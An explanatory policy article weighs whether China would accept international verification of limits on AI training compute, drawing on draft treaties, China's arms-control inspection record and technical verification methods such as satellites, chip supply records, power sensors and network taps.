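# Would China accept international verification of AI compute?

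## What does the objection say, and who makes it?

Proposals for an AI treaty, or for a pause in AI development, usually require the United States and China to limit how they use their most powerful computers and to let each other verify compliance. The limits would apply to AI compute, the processing power from specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Opponents often answer that China would never allow the verification, or that it would sign and then cheat.

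Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. Engineers measure the arithmetic this takes in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication, and they give the size of a training run as its total FLOP. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models", meaning the most capable models of their day. Compute is also the ingredient that governments can most easily control, because anyone can copy an algorithm, but advanced chips are expensive, come from a small number of factories and use a lot of electricity.

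Washington already acts on this through export controls, the US and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to those chips and tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Export controls apply at the point of sale and don't need China's consent, but a treaty does because it requires verification, which means checking that each party keeps its promises. A state can do some of this alone with its own satellites, sensors and spies (arms controllers call these national technical means). For the rest it needs on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a facility under agreed rules. Rivals can hardly skip verification because, as Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, restraint is rational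 for each side only if it has enough confidence that the other is under restraint too.

### What one draft treaty would ask of China

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a detailed draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is low, about a quarter of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that the researchers estimate was used to train DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled American investors in January 2025.

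Enforcing a ceiling on training requires knowing where the chips are, so the draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. In training, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 to 10^15 useful operations a second, depending on numerical precision and how well the software keeps it busy. At that rate, 16 of them would need about two to five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only one to three weeks to reach 10^22. A hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore carry out runs that its owner should have reported, but could not complete a prohibited run in any reasonable time.

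The access that Scher and colleagues propose is intrusive. They want intelligence agencies and police to find existing chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at another party's demand. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, because each government would assume that the other was hiding some chips. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, since the remote methods are immature. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. After two years of unchecked progress, a run of roughly 10^23 FLOP could match an earlier run of 10^24.

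Scher and colleagues concede that neither country has the political will for all this, and that inspection could leak sensitive information. Other proposals would require less. Seventeen Democratic senators urged President Trump in September 2026 to seek common rules with China for testing advanced systems and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to "prepare verification measures". A government might well accept joint testing rules but refuse to allow inspectors in its data centres, so a prediction that China would refuse means little until someone specifies what China would be asked to accept.

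### Three claims that travel together

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and lead US official in the AI talks with China, gave the bluntest recent version of the objection on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the remarks. Bessent was talking about a pause and did not mention inspection, and he did not treat the matter as closed. Eight days later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. By November, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent was describing a new bilateral dialogue with a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

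The heads of the largest American AI companies were arguing the other way by then. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the two countries to agree on a "speed limit", and Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for a coordinated slowdown (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). But Anthropic had acknowledged in June that any pause would be extraordinarily hard to enforce, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

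Behind "the Chinese won't" there are at least three separate claims, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | What to expect from Beijing in negotiations | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| China would refuse verification | It rejects inspection, or avoids talks about limits altogether | Which inspections China has accepted or turned down under other treaties, and how it answers specific requests about AI |
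| China would agree and cheat | It seeks an agreement, preferably one with weak checks | China's compliance with what it has signed, the gains from a secret programme, and the odds of detection |
| Nobody could verify such an agreement | Nothing in particular, since the difficulty would be the same with any country | Engineering tests, and estimates of how many chips a state could hide and what it could train on them |

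The first two claims imply opposite behaviour in negotiations. American negotiators should expect evasion if Beijing means to refuse an agreement, but enthusiasm if it means to sign one and cheat. The claims are consistent only if China would sign an agreement that nobody could check and reject one that somebody could. China's general support for AI governance and its dislike of a particular American plan both fit that position, so neither is much evidence either way. Beijing's response to an actual inspection clause would be more informative.

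The cheating claim also depends on the third claim, because a secret programme is worthwhile only if other governments fail to notice it or fail to act. If verification is impossible, it is impossible in the United States too, so Chinese officials would have the same reason to distrust an American commitment.

### Refusal, while China thinks it can catch up

The most developed argument for refusal comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department. He made it in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. McGuire grants that both governments have an interest in keeping terrorists from building a biological weapon with an AI model, but he thinks Beijing worries more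 about falling further behind the United States. He put China eight months behind and believes its leaders expect to catch up, and a limit on AI development would make that harder. In his view, Beijing values safety talks mainly as a route to American technology. He cites the 2024 talks in Geneva, where the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

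McGuire also writes that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe concessions in arms talks weakened the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which he says frightened the United States and the Soviet Union into their first real agreements. He also says China has a poor record of keeping its arms-control promises.

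He makes all three claims within a few lines of his essay. He says China is "extremely unlikely to agree" to meaningful constraints, that any agreement would be impossible to verify, and that China would probably not comply with it. But he thinks an effective agreement is out of reach only "so long as China believes it has a chance of catching up" and does not fear reprisal for breaking its word. He estimates that tighter export controls could stretch the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months. Beijing would then probably see negotiations that put even modest limits on American AI as in its own interest. It would also be "far more likely to comply", because it would fear that superior American models would help Washington detect and punish a violation. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that any agreement would be impossible to verify. If a larger lead makes detection a credible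 threat, verification is a matter of degree, and some of what he calls impossible could become possible later.

It is unclear whether a wider lead would work as McGuire expects. Bessent made a milder form of his argument during the May summit, saying that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because America was ahead, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. But a government can easily show interest in talks without accepting limits, which is what McGuire has in mind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and a freeze negotiated when China was two years behind could look very much like that. They also favour pressure, through a threat to throttle trade, but they want it to produce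 a mutual deal. The lead also may not be growing. A University of Hong Kong professor quoted by Forlini described the gap as shrinking, and if the professor is right, the US is moving further from the lead that McGuire's argument requires.

McGuire's premise about Chinese priorities is also open to challenge. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that two governments can negotiate without trusting each other if both understand the danger of losing control of an AI system. It reasons that the Communist Party cares most about staying in power, that a rogue model could threaten its rule, and that Beijing probably fears an accident at a rushed American company more than one at home. Like most of McGuire's account, this is inference about the Party's thinking. The two accounts could be compatible, since a government may fear an American accident and still decline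 to slow its own companies.

### Agreement, with the intention to cheat

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg also start from the fact that China is behind, but they reach the opposite prediction. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that China strongly favours AI arms control because "Beijing intends to cheat". In their view, American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The treaty would then help China catch up by slowing everyone else. As precedents, they cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty, Soviet conduct in the Cold War, and China's own handling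 of trade agreements.

They expect Beijing to join because they assume the treaty's limits would bind only the United States, whereas McGuire expects it to stay away because he assumes they would bind China. Their evidence does not fully support their conclusion that China is eager. They cite China's July 2025 action plan on AI governance and its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, but by their own summary these cover cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, all of which a government can want without wanting a ceiling on training.

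Much therefore depends on Dodge and Hochberg's further claim that verification is "almost impossible against an adversary regime". They write that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon with "no inspectable change in inventory". This is a serious objection to any treaty about what people do with AI, but it has less force against the MIRI draft, which regulates how much computing goes into training and where the chips are. They also assert that computing time can't be inspected or capped. Their best evidence is that export controls leak: Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If the US government loses track of chips that American firms design, counting all the chips inside China would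 be harder still. But export controls operate without Chinese cooperation, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that nobody enforces them rigorously. They also disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains these arguments, working from a conversation with one of them.

### No equivalent of tonnage

The third claim doesn't depend on any theory of Chinese motives. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the week before the May 2026 summit, welcomes talks but opposes signing any agreement. It draws a contrast with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships by tonnage, a quantity that one navy could estimate from another's ships. "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain," the institute argues. The number of parameters in a model, the adjustable numbers inside it, is a poor guide to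 what the model can do, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it, so binding limits would hold back whichever country complied.

R Street cites two precedents. The Soviet Union built a vast secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention against such weapons, which is the kind of hidden violation R Street's argument depends on. Japan left the naval treaty system openly in 1934, and better inspection would not have stopped it. That precedent supports a different worry, that a country could comply for years and then leave with its industry intact. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a version of this danger. Their draft agreement does not require existing chips to be destroyed, so a government that renounced it might reach dangerous capabilities before others could intervene.

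Supporters of compute limits can partly answer the tonnage point. They would count chips and total FLOP, which are closer to tonnage than parameters are, although the value of each FLOP rises as algorithms improve. R Street Institute's point about research programmes is stronger. The MIRI draft has to restrict algorithmic research because chip counts lose their meaning over time, and to do this it relies on intelligence gathering, interviews with scientists and whistleblowers. Chinese researchers would have to be willing to tell foreign inspectors what state laboratories were working on, and be able to do so safely.

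## What does China's arms-control record show about inspection?

China has received more international inspections of its chemical industry than any other country, but it has never let foreign inspectors count its nuclear weapons. McGuire cites the nuclear side of this record, Beijing's "longstanding refusal" of substantive arms control with Washington, as a guide to how it would treat an AI agreement. The full record is more mixed. Whether Beijing accepts inspections seems to depend on who the inspectors work for and what else they would see.

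### Chemical plants and civil nuclear sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons. Some of their ingredients are also used to make textiles, pesticides and medicines, so governments must declare the civilian plants that handle these chemicals and admit inspectors from the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). China ratified the convention in April 1997. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 on-site inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial facilities, according to a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the total at 710 three months later, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025).

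China leads the world on this count partly because it has the most plants to declare, so its handling of the visits is better evidence of its enthusiasm than the total is. In a position paper for the convention's 2023 review conference, China (2023) reported 75 industrial inspections from 2018 to the end of 2022, a period that includes the pandemic. To keep the inspections going, it opened five temporary points of entry and let teams in during public holidays. It also wrote that every inspection report had shown faithful compliance, but this is China's own assessment.

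China also asked for simpler procedures, less "arbitrary discretion" in judging results, and fewer repeat visits to plants handling a group of chemicals used in flame retardants. Those plants had grown to 60–70% of all declared facilities in their class. None of these requests challenges the principle of inspection, and any government that wanted to spare its manufacturers trouble might make them.

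This precedent is limited because OPCW teams on routine visits go to plants that China itself has declared. They can confirm that a plant does what China says it does, but not that China has declared every plant. The MIRI draft relies on challenge inspections to find what a government has left out, and scheduled visits to chemical factories are a weak guide to how Beijing would respond to a challenge inspection.

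China's record on civil nuclear power is similar. It joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1984 (Hecker 2026), twenty years after its first nuclear test. The white paper's list of treaties includes a safeguards agreement, which lets the agency check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and an Additional Protocol that supplements it. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only of countries without nuclear weapons. China is one of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, so it could choose which civil sites to offer and exclude its weapons complex.

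### The test ban and the stations at Lop Nur

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, after conducting 45 nuclear tests. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, but it has not entered into force because almost a dozen of the 44 states whose ratification it needs have not ratified it. Weitz notes in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* that these include China and the United States. Meanwhile, an international network of stations monitors for explosions and airborne radioactive particles. The treaty's preparatory commission has certified six such stations in China since December 2016, the latest in Kunming in August 2025.

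In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had refused to allow seismic stations near Lop Nur, its test site in Xinjiang, at a distance comparable to what the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. His account, reported in Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026), comes from only one side of the talks. If it is accurate, this may be the refusal in the whole record most relevant to AI, because the United States was asking only for sensors at an agreed distance from a sensitive site, on terms it already accepted at home.

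Yeaw spoke during a dispute over whether China had cheated. Earlier that month, another State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, had said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. A 2019 State Department compliance report had raised "concerns" about Chinese activities, including some at Lop Nur, but had not directly accused China of a violation. Yeaw added that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had detected an underground explosion in 2020, though some arms-control experts had initially questioned the claim, according to The Washington Times (2026). China's ambassador, Jian Shen, called the accusation "completely unfounded" and a pretext for resuming American tests.

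A confirmed secret test would be strong evidence that China signs agreements and cheats, even though it never ratified the test-ban treaty, because Beijing says it has always honoured its moratorium on testing. For now, outsiders have an American accusation, a Chinese denial and data from a distant seismic station. An on-site inspection might settle the matter, but neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

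### China's own arsenal

China had about 600 nuclear warheads according to Peach (2026), and the number may reach 1,000 by 2030. Beijing has long said that the countries with the largest arsenals must make deep cuts before it joins any negotiation on reductions. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, lapsed in February 2026. Washington called for a successor that included China, but China publicly rejected a three-way negotiation (AFP, *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal*, 2026).

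American and Chinese officials met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Supporters of an AI agreement should worry that China might suspend inspectors' access for the same reason, even if it accepts inspection in principle.

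The white paper's view of transparency also leaves little room for inspectors. The State Council Information Office argues that each country should decide voluntarily what to reveal about its nuclear forces, and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most at present. Its main example is China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which does not reveal how many weapons China has. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, compared the white paper's pledge to keep a minimum arsenal with an American intelligence claim that China had put intercontinental missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought that more detailed transparency was never likely.

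Beijing's position may have softened during 2026. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. CNN's source said China had raised the idea first and that the talks covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) that the two sides had also discussed visits to test sites, but stressed that the contacts were informal and that Reuters could not verify them.

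On 19 November, Xi Jinping hosted Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three agreed to open a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set out no steps towards limits on their arsenals, but Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the other two disarm first.

This is limited evidence that China would accept inspections, because on a visit, unlike an inspection, the host decides what the guests see. China had already taken diplomats from nearly twenty countries around a decommissioned nuclear complex in Chongqing in March. Still, if Chinese officials did propose opening a working weapons laboratory to Americans, "never" overstates their position.

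China officially favours a good deal of verification. In the white paper, it supports an internationally verifiable ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, and verifiable cuts by the largest nuclear powers. It also supports a binding protocol to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no standing inspection system. The United States rejected a draft of such a protocol in 2001, so China's declared position on biological weapons is more favourable to inspection than the US position was then. But Beijing can endorse inspections it doesn't expect to happen, and its endorsement doesn't show how it would negotiate over which laboratories to open.

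### Why a state with nothing to hide might still refuse

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a way to understand why China has accepted some inspections and refused others. Governments that fear their rivals will cheat could avoid the cost of an arms race by allowing enough inspection to make cheating obvious. Coe and Vaynman argue that governments may still refuse because the access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses, which a rival can exploit in a later war or arms race.

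They set this out in a model in which one state may arm in secret while another watches. In each period a secret programme has a probability λ of succeeding. If it fails, the watching state still has a probability τ of detecting the attempt. Success comes to light too, because a newly armed state wants its rival to know. The chance of exposure in any period is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 10% and τ is 50%, for example, exposure has a probability of 55%. An agreement can deter cheating if

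δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here S is the value that would be lost if the agreement collapsed, G is what the cheater gains from having the weapons rather than being caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight a government gives to the next period. The left side is the expected loss from exposure, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. The inequality sets a minimum for τ, and a more useful weapon increases G and so requires better detection.

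There is also a maximum level of inspection. More intrusive access raises τ, but the watching state also learns more about its rival's forces. At some point, it would do better to use that knowledge against its rival than to keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection can satisfy both governments. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two governments could always find a workable agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

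Some states can accept less inspection than others. Coe and Vaynman expect more trouble where the government controls the press, where the military runs the sites in question, and where the same institutions protect the regime at home. China fits these conditions much better than the United States does. Their clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspectors at presidential palaces and at the offices of a security service that both concealed weapons programmes and guarded Saddam himself. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it feared, with reason, that Washington would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

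A country with a smaller arsenal might value secrecy more. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces because it didn't want anyone to know how low its stocks had run, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". China's difficulty is slightly different. Its promise not to strike first is only safe if enough of its missiles would survive an attack, and its force relies mainly on a missile that moves by road, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* explains. That missile's survival depends on an enemy not knowing where it is. If inspections revealed the locations of 200 warheads, they would expose a third of China's arsenal of 600, but a much smaller share of the American or Russian one.

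On this reading, China accepted inspections of its chemical plants because the sites were civilian, the rules applied to every member, and the inspectors answered to an international agency. Sensors close to Lop Nur would have revealed information about its weapons programme to a rival. This reading also implies that China's reasons for secrecy could weaken as its arsenal grows, especially if more of its missiles sit in silos that satellites can see.

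Coe and Vaynman's theory can't show that Beijing's motives are innocent. A government that is cheating will also refuse inspection, and outsiders can't tell the two kinds of refusal apart. China's refusal also has simpler possible explanations. China says that talks with two much larger nuclear powers would be unfair, and it may just want to finish building its arsenal before accepting any limit. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that arms control fails because the United States wants stability to preserve the existing order, while China and Russia want to change it. If he is right, better inspection methods would not produce an agreement, because Beijing would object to the limits themselves.

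### The Soviet Union refused, accepted and cheated

For decades Americans had good reason to say that Moscow would not accept inspection, as they now say of Beijing. In early 1963 the two superpowers were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which most needed inspectors.

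Khrushchev had conceded the principle of inspection by then, and the argument was about quantity and procedure. But the next big dispute was about principle. From 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers and could escape satellites by moving at night. The Americans proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of almost any missile facility. The Soviet government refused because it believed the inspectors would look for weaknesses in Soviet weapons. An American official in 1983 could reasonably have concluded from the talks that Moscow would never let foreigners into its missile plants.

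Four years later Moscow signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman attribute the reversal to changes on both sides. The Americans narrowed their request to a single production site and devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals had resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the army but would hardly affect the balance of power.

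The Americans also no longer wanted the inspections they had demanded. Once they imagined Soviet teams in their own factories, with access to stealth technology and radar, they concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. The CIA recommended doing without inspections. If Moscow had agreed at the start, Washington might have refused. This matters for China because many proposals for AI inspection would apply equally to American companies, and nobody has yet tested whether the US government would let Chinese inspectors in.

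A long history of refusal doesn't establish that a government will always refuse, but the Soviet precedent is limited. Twenty-four years passed between the argument over three or seven inspections and the INF Treaty, and AI is moving much faster than missiles did. The Soviet Union was also roughly equal to the United States in nuclear weapons when it negotiated, which China isn't.

The secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which the R Street Institute cites, supports the sceptics at least as strongly. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Western governments suspected Moscow was violating the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989.

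The convention had no inspectors, and the technology was easy to disguise. Daley notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the chance of detection was well below the minimum needed to deter a government that wanted the weapons, so Moscow could expect to violate the treaty for years without being caught. Supporters of verification can fairly argue that this supports inspection, since nobody could check compliance with the treaty Moscow broke so thoroughly.

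When the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let Americans monitor a missile plant, it was still running a secret biological weapons programme in violation of another treaty. Likewise, the hundreds of chemical inspections carried out in China can't rule out a secret programme elsewhere. An AI agreement that opened China's declared data centres to inspectors would still need a way to find undeclared ones.

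## Could compute be checked without access that China would refuse?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, is the most detailed study of how to check an AI agreement. It gives the verifier two separate tasks. The first is to confirm that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is. The second is to confirm that the country has no undeclared compute, meaning chips or computing work that it has not reported. Undeclared compute may be in a hidden building, or in a known data centre whose owner accounts for only part of its use.

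The main methods run from satellites, which need no permission, to inspectors inside the building.

| Method | What it measures | What China would reveal | Whose consent it needs | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Location and rough size of large sites | Nobody's | In use |
| Power data | Electricity that a site draws | Size of each site and when it is busy | Beijing's, since Chinese grid companies hold the data | Meters exist, but no agreement to share readings |
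| Chip supply records | Who bought which chips | Size and ownership of its stock | Foreign chipmakers' for imports, Beijing's for Chinese-made chips | Partly in use |
| Sensors beside the chips | Current or power that a chip draws | When chips work, and on what type of job | Beijing's and the operator's | Laboratory tests |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, or in and out of the site | Fingerprints of the data, and some of the data itself inside a secure facility | Beijing's and the operator's | Designs and first pilots |
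| Attestation inside the chips | The chip's own signed record of what it ran | Anything from a yes or no to full code, depending on the design | Beijing's and the operator's | Basic versions on sale, treaty versions years away |
| On-site inspection | Whatever inspectors see and count | Layout, staff and any other work at the site | Beijing's | Ready once both sides agree |

Only satellites and foreign chipmakers' sales records work without Chinese consent, so a great deal depends on how much they can find.

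### What outsiders can find on their own

Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and their cooling equipment is visible from above. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs the cooling towers of a much larger one. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, operators more often use air-cooled equipment, which is harder to tell from the equipment on ordinary buildings, and at 100 nothing distinctive is visible.

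The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. It also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If a government is hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders could confidently rule out even a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end of that range difficult to conceal.

Whether this is good enough depends on the treaty's compute limit. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, ten thousand of them would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. A thousand would take about a month, at a site that satellites would probably miss. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ceiling at 10^27 FLOP, which a thousand chips would take about 80 years to reach.

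| H100s at one site | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Would satellites find an unconcealed site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 290 days | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 80 years | Probably not |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 800 years | No |

Under the higher ceiling, no single site small enough to escape satellites could finish a prohibited run in a useful time, so foreign governments could do much of the checking without Beijing's permission. Under the lower ceiling, a site of 10,000 chips could break the limit in three days, so even if satellites had found the building, someone would have to know more or less continuously what it was running. A high ceiling would have to come down over the years as algorithms improved, and each reduction would make China's consent more important.

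Baker and colleagues are more optimistic, but they consider verifying only computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the MIRI ceiling. Their conclusions therefore don't apply to a limit as low as MIRI proposes.

Supply records can reveal chips that satellites miss. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of the remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it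 is a thousand times the size of the 1,000-chip site in the table. An inspector who knows who owns a chip also doesn't necessarily know where it is.

New chips are easier to follow than old ones because their production depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. But these companies' records are weakest for China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Smuggled chips appear in the records under someone else's name. Chips that Chinese factories make for Huawei and other domestic designers would enter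 an international count only if Beijing supplied the figures.

### Devices beside the chips

Hardware-enabled verification means using features built into chips, or devices attached to them, to check what an operator does with the chips. Its supporters hope it could reduce what inspectors would need to see.

The simplest device is a sensor that measures the current a chip draws. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for about 23 hours. A statistical model trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals in which the chip was training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise. The probe doesn't read data or code, so it reveals much less than a visitor would. But Kimpson tested only one chip, running a small model in a laboratory. The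 method also requires a genuine recording of permitted work on the operator's own hardware, so China would still have to let somebody fit the probe and supervise the recording.

A network tap shows more because it records data passing between chips, which a verifier can compare with what the operator declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps turn each piece of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but can't be used to reconstruct the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data inside a secure facility. Computers there rerun the work and compare it with the declaration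 without showing it to the verifier.

Random checks are enough because an operator who falsifies records can't easily keep them out of a large sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k checks catch at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching the operator, however much traffic the data centre handles.

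The design also limits what the verifier can steal. Optical splitters, passive parts that divide a beam of light, let the operator read everything sent to the verifier and confirm that it contains only hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with. The taps would make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out, but only if somebody watched the building for other connections. They would not stop the computation itself. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

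Some testing has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's own pilot, which combines network taps with rerun computations on a rack of H200s. It also describes a set of H100 servers at Lucid Computing, a startup, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures and successes. Amodo has a commercial interest because it builds such devices, so the published failures will be stronger evidence than its confidence that verification is possible.

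### Attestation and flexible guarantees

Chips could also produce cryptographically signed records of what they are or what they have run. Some AI chips already offer a basic form of this, called attestation, to protect customers' data. Baker and colleagues think on-chip methods could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But these methods depend on a supplier that one side may not trust, and operators might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

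The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, through which all its data and instructions would pass. The guarantee processors in a data centre could combine their records and sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP" without disclosing the exact number, the code or the data. If anyone tried to open an enclosure, it would erase the secret key that signs the statements. The owners could also choose to have it destroy the AI chip.

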